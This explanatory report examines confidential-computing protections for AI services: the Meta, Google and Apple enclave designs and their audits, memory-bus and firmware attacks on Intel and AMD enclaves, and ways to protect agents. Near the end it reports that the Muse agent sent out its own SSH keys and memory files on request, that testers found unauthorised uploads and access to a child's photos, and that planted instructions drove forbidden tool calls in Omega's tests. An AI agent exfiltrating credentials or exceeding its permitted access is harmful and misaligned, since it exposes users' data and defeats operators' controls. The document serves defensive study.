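Meta blocks remote logins, but engineers still need some information when a server fails, so the enclave can send out only log messages that match an approved list. The rules for this filter are part of the measured software, so Meta cannot loosen them without changing the measurement. The filter does not apply during start-up, before the enclave creates the keys for users' connections. Apple has no general-purpose log to filter, which leaves fewer opportunities for mistakes but presumably makes faults harder to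 diagnose.

Some models in Meta's system classify the text they receive, and an engineer watching the internal traffic might infer the result from how much data follows. Meta says it designed the system to hide the size of this traffic from its staff.

The enclave also needs a reliable clock. Its software expires after weeks or months, depending on the type, and an operator who could turn back the clock could keep a faulty version in use. Meta gets an authenticated time when the enclave starts, then measures elapsed time with a counter that the hypervisor cannot influence.

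WhatsApp users can turn on reports that record what their phone sent, what came back and which attestations it received. A researcher could use the report to check a session afterwards. The reports are off by default, so most people will probably never see one. If a user allows web searches, the search queries leave the enclave in readable form.

### How a request loses its sender's name

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a request, but the network address still shows where it came from. An attacker who has compromised one server could use the address to send a particular person's requests to that server. All three systems therefore use an anonymous credential and a relay to separate a user's identity from the request.

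The credential shows that a request comes from a legitimate user without showing which one. Apple and Google use blind signatures based on RSA, a common form of public-key cryptography. In simplified form, the phone chooses a token $t$ and a random number $r$, then sends the company

$$b = H(t)\,r^e \bmod N,$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $(N,e)$ is the company's public key. The random factor $r^e$ hides the token. Once the company has checked that the phone is entitled to a credential, it signs $b$ with its private key $d$:

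$$b^d = H(t)^d\,r \bmod N.$$

The phone removes $r$ and keeps $H(t)^d$, a valid signature on a token the company has never seen. When the phone later uses the token, a server can verify the signature but cannot match it to the signing request.

Meta's anonymous credentials serve the same purpose, though a phone can use each one a limited number of times. Meta could identify a user by giving them a unique key, because any credential made with that key would be theirs. To prevent this, Meta has Fastly distribute the keys, and the phone checks its credentials against them.

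The relay then removes the phone's address. Its operator can see who is connecting but cannot read the encrypted request. The company's gateway receives the request without the address and passes it to an enclave. Neither the operator nor the company can link the contents to the user unless they work together.

Meta makes an exception for some features, letting the phone connect to an enclave over Meta's own network after the system has selected that enclave anonymously. This can reveal the user's address to Meta, which could then learn that someone is using the service, and when. Meta tries to prevent targeting by choosing later connections at random, limiting retries and requiring a minimum number of available servers.

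Apple also has the phone encrypt each request for only a small group of servers. The load balancer suggests the group without receiving information that identifies the user. An attacker who compromises one server can therefore read only a small share of requests and cannot choose whose requests those are.

This protection works less well for an agent than for a single question. Suppose an attacker controls one server in a thousand and every request goes to a server at random. The chance that at least one of $n$ requests reaches the attacker is

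$$1-(1-0.001)^n.$$

A single question has a 0.1% chance of exposure, but a dinner-planning agent that sends 20 requests has about a 2% chance of exposing at least one. Most of those requests repeat the same facts about the guests, so an attacker needs only one of them. Removing the network address from that request wouldn't protect Mike, because the text names him.

### Meta's system before launch

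Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing before its release to WhatsApp users. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. The auditors describe four in detail, and in each case a phone could have accepted an attestation that did not justify trusting the system.

The first involved configuration files that the enclave loaded after the chip had measured it. A malicious insider at Meta could have changed a setting so that the enclave also ran the insider's code. That code could have copied every message while the attestation still showed the approved software. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain and rejects dangerous ones.

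Another problem was that the measurement did not include the tables that list a machine's hardware for the operating system. The hypervisor supplies these tables, so someone who controlled it could have listed false hardware and gained access to protected memory, including messages or encryption keys. Meta wrote a start-up program that checks the tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement.

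The auditors also found that WhatsApp trusted the patch level reported by AMD's firmware without verifying it. Researchers have shown how to extract encryption keys from some older versions of this firmware. An attacker who had compromised such a version could have made it report a newer one, and the phone would have accepted it. WhatsApp now checks the version against a certificate signed by AMD, which the firmware cannot forge, and rejects versions below a minimum.

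The last of the four was that the attestation report contained no nonce from the phone, so the phone could not check that the report was fresh. An attacker who broke into an enclave once and took its report and connection keys could have used them indefinitely to impersonate it and collect users' messages. Meta now puts a nonce from each connection into the report. Trail of Bits also recommends tying the report to a record of the whole opening exchange between phone and server.

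Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It left the other eight open and explained each decision in the published audit. The auditors rated all eight as low severity or informational.

One issue was which processors the system should accept, because AMD's design does not fully protect against advanced physical attacks. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an outside log, with a similar purpose to Apple's hardware ledger. Reproducible builds proved harder, and Trail of Bits reports progress but not a complete solution.

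The audit is strong evidence that Meta removed serious faults before they could affect users, but weaker evidence about the software running today. Meta updates the enclave's base software about once a week and has long since replaced the version the auditors examined.

### What NCC Group found at Google

Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days on Google's system between spring and autumn 2025. They spent 21 on the overall architecture, 64 on detailed reviews of selected parts and 15 on the public report. They did not review the AMD-based enclave platform or the phone apps that use the service.

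They reported 11 findings and rated none of them high or critical.

| Rating | Findings |
|---|---|
| Medium | Two ways to exhaust the memory of programs that use Google's session software; a timing leak that could identify users |
| Low | An incomplete record of the session protocol; fragile checks on Android phones' keys; misleading documentation; a way for malicious apps to use up a phone's quota |
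| Informational | Possible collusion between Google and a relay company; misuse of manufacturers' certificates; usage limits that depend on keys in users' phones; program output visible after a crash |

Trail of Bits found 28 issues in Meta's system, but these figures do not show that Google's was safer. The two auditors examined different parts of different systems, and their public accounts do not give comparable measures of effort.

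The timing leak affects the relay system that hides users' addresses. A phone first requests a credential from a Google server, which can identify the device. Soon afterwards, an anonymous request reaches the model. If only one person is using the service at that moment, an insider who can see both events can infer who sent the request. Unusually large requests or regular habits could also reveal a user's identity.

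Google acknowledged the risk but called it theoretical, arguing that so many people use the service at once that their traffic hides any one person's. Anderson and colleagues agreed that this makes the leak hard to exploit, but they described timing as the most prominent privacy risk in the system because a lone insider could attempt a timing attack with little chance of detection. They understood that Google was developing a further defence.

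Google's argument is most convincing for ordinary questions at busy times. An agent may stand out more because it sends long requests in quick succession. NCC Group also noted that the system did not pad messages to hide their length.

The faults in attestation were subtler. Google's session protocol did not record and verify the complete opening exchange between phone and server, and NCC Group could not determine whether anyone could exploit this gap. Trail of Bits recommended that Meta add the same protection. NCC Group also criticised how Google's servers verify that an Android phone is genuine, calling the method fragile and possibly insecure.

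One function in the session software could report success even when no attestation had passed. Other code should prevent this, so the consultants did not count it among the 11 findings. They still advised Google to make the function fail in that case.

Google's log had problems too. The instructions for auditors did not explain which signing keys to trust, so an auditor following them could have approved a program signed with an attacker's key. A tool for checking the log also repeated invalid input without reporting an error, which could have misled auditors. Google says it has fixed the tool.

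When NCC Group published its report in November 2025, Google said it was working on the findings. Google was addressing the two memory problems, and the consultants understood that it was also designing a fix for the incomplete protocol record.

Some of the review depended on Google's own account. The consultants could not reach certain internal systems, so Google staff shared a screen and showed them that programs did not save the contents of memory when they crashed. The consultants also looked through more than 370 connections to other Google services, but only briefly. Google says in its launch brief that an external auditor validated the system's design. NCC Group's work supports that claim reasonably well, but it is weaker evidence of how every part of the running service behaves.

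### Apple's outside checks

MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) records a flaw in how Apple's server software handled file locations. An attacker with privileged network access could have used it to obtain sensitive information until Apple improved its validation in a new release. A researcher found the flaw in Apple's public research environment and received $150,000, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026).

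Apple has also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over provisioning, the process of preparing servers and admitting them to the fleet. Such an examination tests whether a company followed effective procedures over a period of time. It can help show that Apple admits only the servers it intends to, but it is not a search for programming mistakes like the one above.

### Where the protections failed

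None of these reviewers broke the encryption or defeated the isolation built into the chips. Trail of Bits attributes the flaws it found to gaps in how Meta built and deployed the system, and thinks other companies are likely to make the same mistakes. Several of the flaws arose where an enclave takes in data that its measurement does not cover.

Suppose the measurement identifies a program $P$, and $u$ is everything the operator can feed into it, such as settings or descriptions of hardware. Attestation shows that the enclave is running $P$, but what the enclave actually does depends on $P(u)$. To keep messages private from the operator, the program has to be safe for every possible input:

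$$\forall u \in U:\quad P(u)\ \text{does not reveal the user's data}.$$

Developers can make this easier by measuring more of the inputs, so that an operator can change fewer of them unnoticed. They can also make the program reject dangerous inputs. Meta added the hardware tables to the measurement and restricted the settings. Apple likewise fixed its flaw by improving validation. NCC Group could not tell whether some of Google's programs relied on configuration files that the log did not cover, and recommended logging those files too.

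Ordinary tests can miss such faults because they mostly check that a system works when everyone behaves as expected. Trail of Bits thinks developers would have found many of Meta's problems if they had deliberately supplied malicious data or made components misbehave. This kind of test could also catch the fault in Google's function that accepted a missing attestation.

What each company publishes determines who can look for the remaining faults. The researcher who found Apple's flaw could study the server software without a contract from Apple. Meta offers its programs to researchers it considers eligible. When Google launched its system, even a professional auditor needed the company's permission to check whether its servers were running the software recorded in its log.

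## Attacks on the hardware beneath enclaves

The reviewers of Apple's, Google's and Meta's systems did not break the chips' own encryption and isolation. Since autumn 2025, academic researchers have broken both protections on current Intel and AMD server processors. Some of their attacks require opening the server, and others require only control of the software that runs it.

### Why encrypted memory can leak

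Data inside a processor is unencrypted so that the processor can work on it. An encryption engine scrambles data as it leaves for the memory modules, so someone who taps the wires in between (the memory bus) sees only ciphertext.

Intel and AMD servers encrypt memory deterministically. If $K$ is the key, $a$ the address in memory and $m$ the data, the ciphertext is

$$c = E_K(a, m).$$

This formula includes no value that changes with every write, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. An observer can therefore tell when a value repeats at that address.

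If an enclave stored a guest's yes-or-no answers at one fixed address, an observer would see only two different ciphertexts there. After learning once which one means yes, the observer could read every later answer without the encryption key. Long messages are harder to read this way because whole blocks of text rarely repeat at the same address. Cryptographic keys are more exposed because a program that uses a key can produce patterns of repeated values that depend on that key.

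Engineers know how to prevent this. The encryption can include a value $n$ that changes with every write:

$$c = E_K(a, n, m).$$

Intel's older SGX enclaves for personal computers had this protection, but they supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Intel dropped the protection when it extended SGX to servers, which support up to a terabyte. A software update cannot restore it, because the encryption engine is part of the chip. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), a proposal for verifying who manages a server, concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now.

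### TEE.fail

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that an attacker could exploit this with an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. They built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. The attack takes three minutes, according to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

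The researchers tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's notice about the research, *TEE.fail* (2025), also covers fourth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6.

On a fully updated Intel machine, the team recovered the key that certifies the machine's attestation reports. They could then sign a report for any software on any computer, even one without an enclave. If a dishonest host used this attack on the dinner agent, the user's laptop would receive a report with a valid signature and certificates leading back to Intel. The report could also include the laptop's nonce and the connection's public key, so the laptop would send Mike's messages to an ordinary server, where the host could read them.

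The attack also undermined NVIDIA's protection for graphics chips. NVIDIA's scheme relies on the processor's confidential virtual machine to confirm the connection to the GPU, and the researchers could now fake that confirmation. They could then present a genuine GPU report from a different computer instead of forging one. They ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without any enclave protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation.

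Researchers extracted signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5. The chip's "ciphertext hiding" feature stops the hypervisor from reading memory even in encrypted form, but it has no effect on a device attached to the bus. The attack worked even though the targeted program used constant-time code, which keeps its running time from depending on the key.

Stealing one key can also expose many machines. Secret, a blockchain network that promises private computation, shared a single master key among all its validators. Chuang and colleagues obtained this key by attacking one validator's enclave. A private AI service would have the same weakness if it gave all its enclaves one long-lived key to users' data.

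The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared weeks earlier, but worked only on DDR4, an older generation of memory. WireTap attacked Intel's SGX by observing the memory bus. Battering RAM worked against both Intel and AMD. It redirected memory addresses, so it could change protected data as well as read it. KU Leuven, where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, says their device cost less than 50 euros.

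### Old data that passes as new

Intel's newer server chips have an optional defence, called cryptographic integrity. According to Intel (2026), the memory system stores a short tag with each small block of data:

$$t = \text{MAC}_K(c, a, \text{ownership}),$$

where MAC is a keyed checksum and the ownership bit marks data that belongs to an enclave. When the processor reads the block, it computes the tag again. If someone has altered the ciphertext or moved it to another address, the tags do not match.

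Intel (2025) says this mode adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode takes up some of the memory that servers use to correct errors, which makes the servers somewhat less reliable.

The tag does not record when the data was written. An old ciphertext and its old tag still match each other, so the processor accepts them as current. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, compare such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. Their device, disclosed in September 2026 and built from parts that cost $159, drops selected writes, so the processor keeps using the old contents. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack to actively interfere with DDR5, the memory in today's cloud servers.

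In Intel TDX's default mode, the researchers read the memory of another confidential virtual machine. They did not show this with cryptographic integrity switched on. In both modes, they could start their own virtual machine and make it falsely attest that it was running approved software. A data-centre operator could use this to run a program that copies every message while users' devices see the expected measurement. DDRop can also interfere with AMD's confidential virtual machines, but the researchers demonstrated forged attestation only on Intel's.

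### Attacks that need only software

The operator's software can also learn about an enclave from how the enclave uses shared hardware. TDXRay, one such side-channel attack, traces which parts of memory an Intel confidential virtual machine uses. These addresses can reveal information even if the attacker can't read the contents. For instance, a program that prepares text for a language model looks up pieces of words in a table, so the addresses it reads may hint at the words.

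PowerHooK uses readings of a processor's power consumption to extract parts of encryption keys from AMD's confidential virtual machines. AMD regards it as another way to exploit known vulnerabilities. In *TDXRay*, AMD says that the techniques in that research are known and outside the scope of its own protection.

Hardware makers leave much of the defence against side channels to enclave developers. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, say that developers can address most side channels in the application. For example, developers can write code that reads the same memory addresses whatever the private text contains, but this is much harder for a complete language-model service than for a short encryption routine.

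Other attacks of 2026 gave the operator far more than hints. The table lists those disclosed against AMD's SEV-SNP.

| Attack and month | Chips | What researchers showed | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp, January | Zen 1 to Zen 5, with hyperthreading on | Takeover of a protected virtual machine | Updates issued |
| Fabricked, April | EPYC servers | Reading and changing protected memory, forged reports | Updates issued |
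| BadFuse, May | EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP | Theft of a chip's root secret, forged reports | No action thought necessary |
| Mior, November | Zen 5, possibly Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Reading and changing protected memory, forged reports | Security firmware dated August, platform firmware planned for December |
| Skyfall, November | EPYC servers | Recovery of saved processor data and a disk-encryption key | Microcode dated August, platform firmware planned for November |

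According to CISPA, the German research centre that announced it, StackWarp lets an attacker skip password checks or run code inside the virtual machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes the April flaw as giving a malicious host full access to supposedly protected memory.

Mior comes from some of the same researchers as Fabricked but exploits a separate flaw. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the team's own account, describes it as a software-only attack, though it requires a device such as a graphics card in the server and control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, even with ciphertext hiding on. The team tested only one processor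 model.

Google and Meta both use AMD processors for their private AI services, but Mior and Skyfall attacked test machines rather than either service. Intel's absence from the table doesn't show that its chips are safer, because researchers may have studied AMD's more closely.

Software attacks are easier to repeat than physical ones because an administrator or intruder could run them on many servers remotely. But chipmakers can often block these attacks with updates, as AMD has done. A user's device can then refuse any server whose attestation report shows old firmware, provided the reported version is genuine.

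Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, broke that condition on EPYC Milan. AMD starts with a root secret inside the chip and derives the secret for each firmware version with a chain of hashes, in simplified form

$$s_{v-1} = H(s_v).$$

Repeatedly hashing a newer version's secret produces the secrets for older versions, but nobody can reverse the hash to get a newer secret. Shen and Qin's BadFuse attack recovers the root secret at the start of this hash chain, which lets an attacker compute the secret for any version.

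AMD replied, correctly, that the attack depends on an earlier one, which exploits a vulnerability the company had already disclosed. But an update cannot make a stolen root secret private again, and the thief can sign reports that show the update as installed. A cautious user's device would have to reject this generation of chips, or at least accept only machines whose history it had reason to trust.

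### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the interposer attacks work, but they say physical attacks lie outside their threat models. AMD says in its reply to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it plans no mitigations. Intel did not issue a CVE (the standard public identifier for a security flaw) for WireTap or Battering RAM. It said it had never promised that its memory encryption would provide integrity or protection against replayed data when an attacker has physical access.

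Intel had stated these limits years earlier in a 2021 paper, and AMD in a 2020 one. An enclave is still useful despite these limits, because it protects the dinner messages from malware on the host and from a curious administrator working remotely, unless the malware or administrator can exploit a software flaw.

Confidential inference is often supposed to keep out the data-centre operator, who has physical access to the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several ways an attacker could get that access: a technician or contractor might be able to reach the server racks, someone could tamper with a machine before delivery, or a government could compel access. DDRop needs only one brief visit, after which the attacker can work entirely through software.

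These attacks also require control of the server's software, so a company that keeps its technicians and system administrators in separate teams makes it harder for one dishonest employee to carry them out. This separation does not help if the company itself is dishonest, or if a government can order both teams to cooperate.

An attacker also does not have to steal an attestation key from the data centre. Chuang and colleagues point out that some blockchain networks accept any machine that passes attestation, wherever it is. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to present an unprotected computer as an enclave. To harm the dinner agent's user, the attacker would still need to redirect the laptop's connection. But if the laptop checks only that the report comes from a genuine chip, guards at the real data centre would not prevent the attack.

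Running the agent's model on the user's laptop avoids this problem, although a thief would also have physical access to the laptop. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that owners of everyday laptops and phones need not worry about DDRop.

### Checking whose machine it is

Since better memory encryption is not coming soon, most countermeasures try to establish where the machine is and who looks after it. The simplest is to accept only listed machines. Every enclave processor has its own identifier, so a device can require

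$$\text{Accept} \iff \text{Attested} \land (\text{chip ID} \in L) \land \neg\text{Revoked},$$

where $L$ is a list of machines that a trusted organisation says it controls.

TEE Anchor implements such a list with certificates. The organisation signs the identifier of each of its processors, and the user's device compares the signed identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. In a test on Intel TDX, this added about 5 milliseconds. A key stolen from some other server fails this check because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to a processor that is not on the list. If the organisation sells a machine or discovers an attack on it, it can revoke that machine's certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

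Intel is developing a similar system. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud company. AMD lets registered cloud providers sign reports with a key that identifies the provider. Sakurai objects that each system works with only one maker's chips and that AMD's appears to be open only to cloud companies. TEE Anchor supports both Intel and AMD chips.

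These lists keep out strangers' machines, but they cannot stop an organisation from attacking its own machines. Sakurai says the guarantee depends on trust in the organisation's physical security. TEE Anchor does not try to prevent attacks by a rogue technician at a listed data centre or by a cloud company acting on a government order.

A shared hardware ledger makes it harder for one organisation to add a suspicious machine. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a signed, append-only registry that links chips to physical locations. Several organisations run it, and a majority must approve each addition. Members may visit the machine or attach a tamper-evident radio tag. Apple's ledger of Google's hardware serves a similar purpose. But a ledger entry shows only that someone checked a machine and recorded it, and a technician could still open the server afterwards.

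Another approach adds a second root of trust. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance, which checks the enclave's report together with evidence from a separate security chip, or a virtual version of one, that the cloud operator certifies. An attacker with only a stolen Intel key could not produce this evidence. *Mind the Gap*, which explains the design, describes one root as coming from the chip maker and the other from the data-centre operator. The second root can expose an impostor when the operator is honest, but a dishonest operator can certify its own tampered machine. The security chip also has weaknesses of its own, and reading its evidence takes 300 to 550 milliseconds.

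Apple's two roots of trust from independent vendors protect against a stolen signing key, but the user still has to trust whoever guards the hardware. Locks, cameras and tamper switches can make an attack slower or more obvious, but a remote user has to rely on the operator or an auditor to confirm that they work.

| Countermeasure | What it helps against | Whom the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
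| List of accepted machines | Reports from a stranger's server | The organisation that signs the list and guards the machines |
| Shared hardware ledger | One organisation secretly adding machines | The members who inspect machines and approve entries |
| Operator's second root of trust | A stolen attestation key used elsewhere | The data-centre operator |
| Physical guarding | Thieves and individual insiders | The operator and its auditors |
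| Anonymous routing | Attacks aimed at a chosen person | The relay company, which must not collude with the provider |

Anonymous routing leaves an attacker with only a random share of requests. If the attacker controls $m$ servers alongside $N$ honest ones, that share is

$$\frac{m}{N+m}.$$

The share is small while $m$ is small, but an insider with a stolen attestation key might be able to add fake servers without opening another machine. If the insider added 1,000 of them alongside 1,000 honest servers, the fake servers would receive half of all requests. A reliable list of accepted hardware would keep them out, so the protection from routing depends partly on the organisation that keeps the list.

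## Protecting a whole agent: memory, credentials and helpers

When a WhatsApp user asks for a summary, the phone checks Meta's enclave, sends the messages and gets one answer back, and the enclave keeps nothing once the session ends. The dinner agent works for longer. It may start on Monday, wait two days for a guest to reply, log in to a booking site on Wednesday and ask another company's agent to find a table. Monday's attestation report identifies the software the enclave loaded that day, but it cannot show that the notes the agent reads on Wednesday are the latest ones, that nobody has copied the booking password, or that the other company's agent runs in an enclave.

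Research has mostly protected single calls rather than whole agents. Forough and colleagues rated seven designs against their nine security goals. Only one design, a way for Arm enclaves to share memory, directly kept outsiders from reading an agent's memory, and only two directly protected tool calls. None fully ensured freshness, so an agent using any of them might still act on old notes or messages that someone passed off as new.

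### Google's plan for a memory in the cloud

Google's Private AI Compute used to erase all context at the end of each task. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory for it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, describes how it would work:

1. Google's cloud stores each user's memory in a separate encrypted database. Only the user's devices hold the keys.
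2. When the model needs the memory, a device opens an encrypted channel to an enclave, whose software it can check first.
3. The enclave decrypts the data in isolated memory and handles the request.
4. It saves any new context and encrypts the data again.

A dinner agent could then read about Mike's allergy on the user's phone and still have the note when the user moved to a laptop. Anyone who copied the database from Google's storage, or a court that ordered Google to hand it over, would get only encrypted data.

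The third step is the main danger because every task raises the chance of reaching a compromised server, as every request does on Apple's servers. If an attacker controls one server in a thousand, a fact that the phone sends once to a stateless service has a 0.1% chance of exposure. But if every task opens the whole memory on a randomly chosen server, five tasks a day raise that chance to 84% after a year, assuming nobody notices the attacker in that time. The attacker would also get everything else in the memory. The risk falls sharply if the enclave decrypts only the entries that a task needs, since finding a free table doesn't require the note about Mike's affair. A stateless service can lose its advantage if the phone sends a full digest of personal facts with every request.

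The enclave must also clear its working memory properly. Forough and colleagues cite LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one customer on a shared graphics chip reconstruct another's conversation from data left in memory.

Long jobs make an agent's notes harder to protect. If the keys that decrypt the notes stay on the user's phone and the phone is off, the agent must either stop or rely on an enclave that keeps the notes readable for hours.

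If Google does not hold the keys, a user who loses the only device that does would also lose the memory. Keeping the keys on a second device would solve that problem but give thieves another place to find them. A recovery service would also help, but the user would have to trust whoever ran it. Someone who seizes a phone and can unlock it may not need to extract a key, because they could ask the assistant about Mike. If the user's devices share a memory, the answer could draw on conversations from the other devices.

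Encryption also does not stop the storage operator from restoring an old copy of the database. If the agent recorded the allergy on Tuesday, Monday's copy would still decrypt correctly but would not include it. To detect this, the enclave needs a version number that the operator cannot turn back. The user's devices could store that number.

*MemTrust* (2026), a proposed design for protecting agent memory, divides memory systems into five layers: storage, extraction, learning, retrieval and governance. Encrypting stored data protects only the first. Extracting facts from messages, learning the user's habits and retrieving relevant notes generally require readable text, so that work also has to happen inside the enclave or on the device.

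Pogorelec writes that the memory is planned. Google has published an updated technical brief, a public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit, but it presents the move between devices as an example of what the design could do.

### Meta's virtual machine for each user

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls it "secure" and "private". SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026) reports that each user gets a virtual machine in Meta's cloud that holds both the agent and the user's data. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) describes one observed machine with two virtual processors, about 8 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of storage. Files remain between sessions, but the same machine does not run continuously.

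An ordinary virtual machine separates users from one another, but it does not keep Meta out. *Meta Muse AI Agent Raises Privacy Concerns at Launch* (Chen, 2026) reports that Muse launched without a confidential mode that would do so, and that Meta planned to add one later in 2026. On 25 September, *Meta needs you to believe it cares about privacy* (Fried, 2026) still described the mode as "soon-to-be-available". If users do not see the option in their settings, it is safer to assume that Meta can read their machine. Meta may also train its models on users' interactions unless they opt out.

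The confidential mode will have to cover more than the user's machine, because the web browser and the model may run elsewhere, according to XenoSpectrum. If the dinner agent's notes were stored in a confidential virtual machine but the model ran on an ordinary server, Meta could read the notes as soon as they entered the model's context.

In *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem*, James (2026) describes asking Muse to archive every file it could see and send the archive to Google Drive. Muse sent 6.8 gigabytes, which appeared to include memory files, agent logs and SSH key files, which programs use to log in to other computers. The files came from the environment for James's own session, so this was not a leak between users. But a confidential mode would not prevent a similar transfer to someone else, because the agent itself sent the files out. Nor would it necessarily prevent the problems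 that Chen says Meta's own testers found before launch, including unauthorised uploads and access to a child's private iCloud photos.

Meta also has to protect its own systems from the virtual machines. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports on a flaw that could have let a Muse user break out of its virtual machine and reach sensitive internal databases. Meta fixed it just before launch. A confidential virtual machine protects its contents from the host, but the host still needs ordinary isolation against whatever runs inside.

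| System | What the cloud keeps between tasks | What one compromised server could reveal | What losing the device means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless enclave | Nothing | The current request and any context the device sent | The user loses any memory stored only there |
| Google's planned memory | An encrypted database | The current request and whatever memory the enclave decrypts | The user loses the memory unless another device has the keys |
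| Muse without the confidential mode | Files that Meta can read | Potentially everything on the user's machine | The files remain in Meta's cloud |

### Passwords inside the enclave

Forough and colleagues describe a protected agent whose credentials are inside the same attested boundary as the language model, the memory and the program that checks tool calls. The user's laptop could withhold the access token for the booking site until the enclave supplied a valid attestation report, just as a model's owner withholds the key to the weights. The cloud operator would then never see the token in readable form.

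That protects the token from the operator, but not from an agent misled by a planted instruction. The enclave therefore needs an internal barrier like the credential proxy in Anthropic's hosted service. If the proxy adds the token only to requests to the booking site, a planted instruction might cause a wrong booking but could not make the model reveal the token.

The booking site usually cannot verify that a request came from the enclave, so a stolen token works from anywhere. The attacks on AMD and Intel chips are a good reason to limit in advance the damage a stolen credential can do. A thief can do much less with a token that permits one booking and expires after an hour than with the password to the user's mailbox.

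### Omega: many agents in one enclave

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that protects the agents, the model and the software supervising them. Omega puts many agents into one confidential virtual machine on an AMD server and runs the model on an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode, whereas AgenTEE gives each part of an agent its own enclave.

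Omega uses this arrangement because separate machines are slow and use a lot of memory. In the paper's tests, a confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start, while Omega started an agent in about a tenth of a second. An AMD server can also run only about 500 confidential virtual machines at once.

AMD's processors can divide a confidential virtual machine into privilege levels, and Omega uses three:

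| Level | What runs there | Its job |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the most privileged | A small trusted monitor | Measures the software that loads after it and sets what the other levels can access |
| 1 | The platform and the orchestrator | Start agents, check their requests, and control storage, the network and the GPU |
| 2 | The agents and the program that serves the model | Do the user's work |

Each agent runs in a "trustlet", a sandbox with its own memory and no direct access to the network or the disk. The dinner agent would have to go through the platform for every search, message and booking. The hardware levels keep agents away from the software that supervises them, but agents share a level, so the platform has to keep them apart by controlling which memory each one can use. A serious bug in the platform could expose every agent in the machine, which would be less likely if each agent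 had its own machine.

Omega keeps the agents' long-term memory in an encrypted log. The platform numbers each entry with a counter that only goes up, so it can detect when the storage operator returns an earlier version.

#### How Omega checks tool calls

The user or the agent's developer writes a policy in a small rule language. For the dinner agent, a rule for bookings might be

$$
\begin{aligned}
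\text{Allow} \iff{} & (\text{site} \in S) \land (\text{function} = \text{book}) \\
& \land (\text{calls} \le 1) \land \text{UserAllows},
\end{aligned}
$$

where $S$ is the list of approved booking sites. The orchestrator evaluates the rule outside the agent's sandbox, so the agent cannot alter or skip it. If a request breaks the rule, the orchestrator blocks it and returns an error, and the agent can try something else.

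The orchestrator also records each action and decision in a log that reveals any later changes to it, and the user receives the relevant entries with the result. Omega attests the platform once, then issues a smaller report for each task to avoid repeating every check. The smaller report covers the agent's code, the model, the policy, the request, the result and a nonce from the user. Bodea and colleagues used the Tamarin prover to show that, if the chip makers' attestation works, a valid report means a genuine Omega system produced the result.

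The tests of the policies used five kinds of planted instruction, with 20 user prompts for each and simulated tools. Without a policy, the instructions caused a forbidden action in 90% to 100% of cases. With policies, none succeeded, but stopping one kind, which changed the amount of a bank transfer, depended on the user noticing the problem and refusing permission.

The researchers wrote each policy for an attack they already knew about, which makes the zero less impressive. A user would have to anticipate each attack. The booking rule above, for example, would not stop planted text from steering the party to a bad restaurant on an approved site.

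Blocking a harmful action also does not finish the user's task. The largest model the researchers tested made the correct tool call 99% of the time under normal conditions. With planted instructions in its context, the rate fell to 71%, and the policy raised it only to 81%. The smallest model's rate fell from 76% to 18%, and the policy raised it to 27%.

#### What Omega costs

| Measurement | Result |
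|---|---|
| Time per step, compared with one confidential virtual machine per agent | 5–20% less |
| Time per step, compared with ordinary virtual machines | 7% more on average |
| Time per step, compared with containers, a lighter form of isolation | 36% more on average |
| Checking one tool call | About 40 milliseconds, against 1.67 seconds for a model request |
| Peak memory, compared with one confidential virtual machine per agent | About a tenth |
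| Attesting the platform, model and agent | 8.3, 15.6 and 1.6 seconds |

The step times exclude the time spent measuring the software, although Omega can reuse most of those measurements. A 25-second wait on first use would be tolerable with an agent that takes minutes to arrange a dinner.

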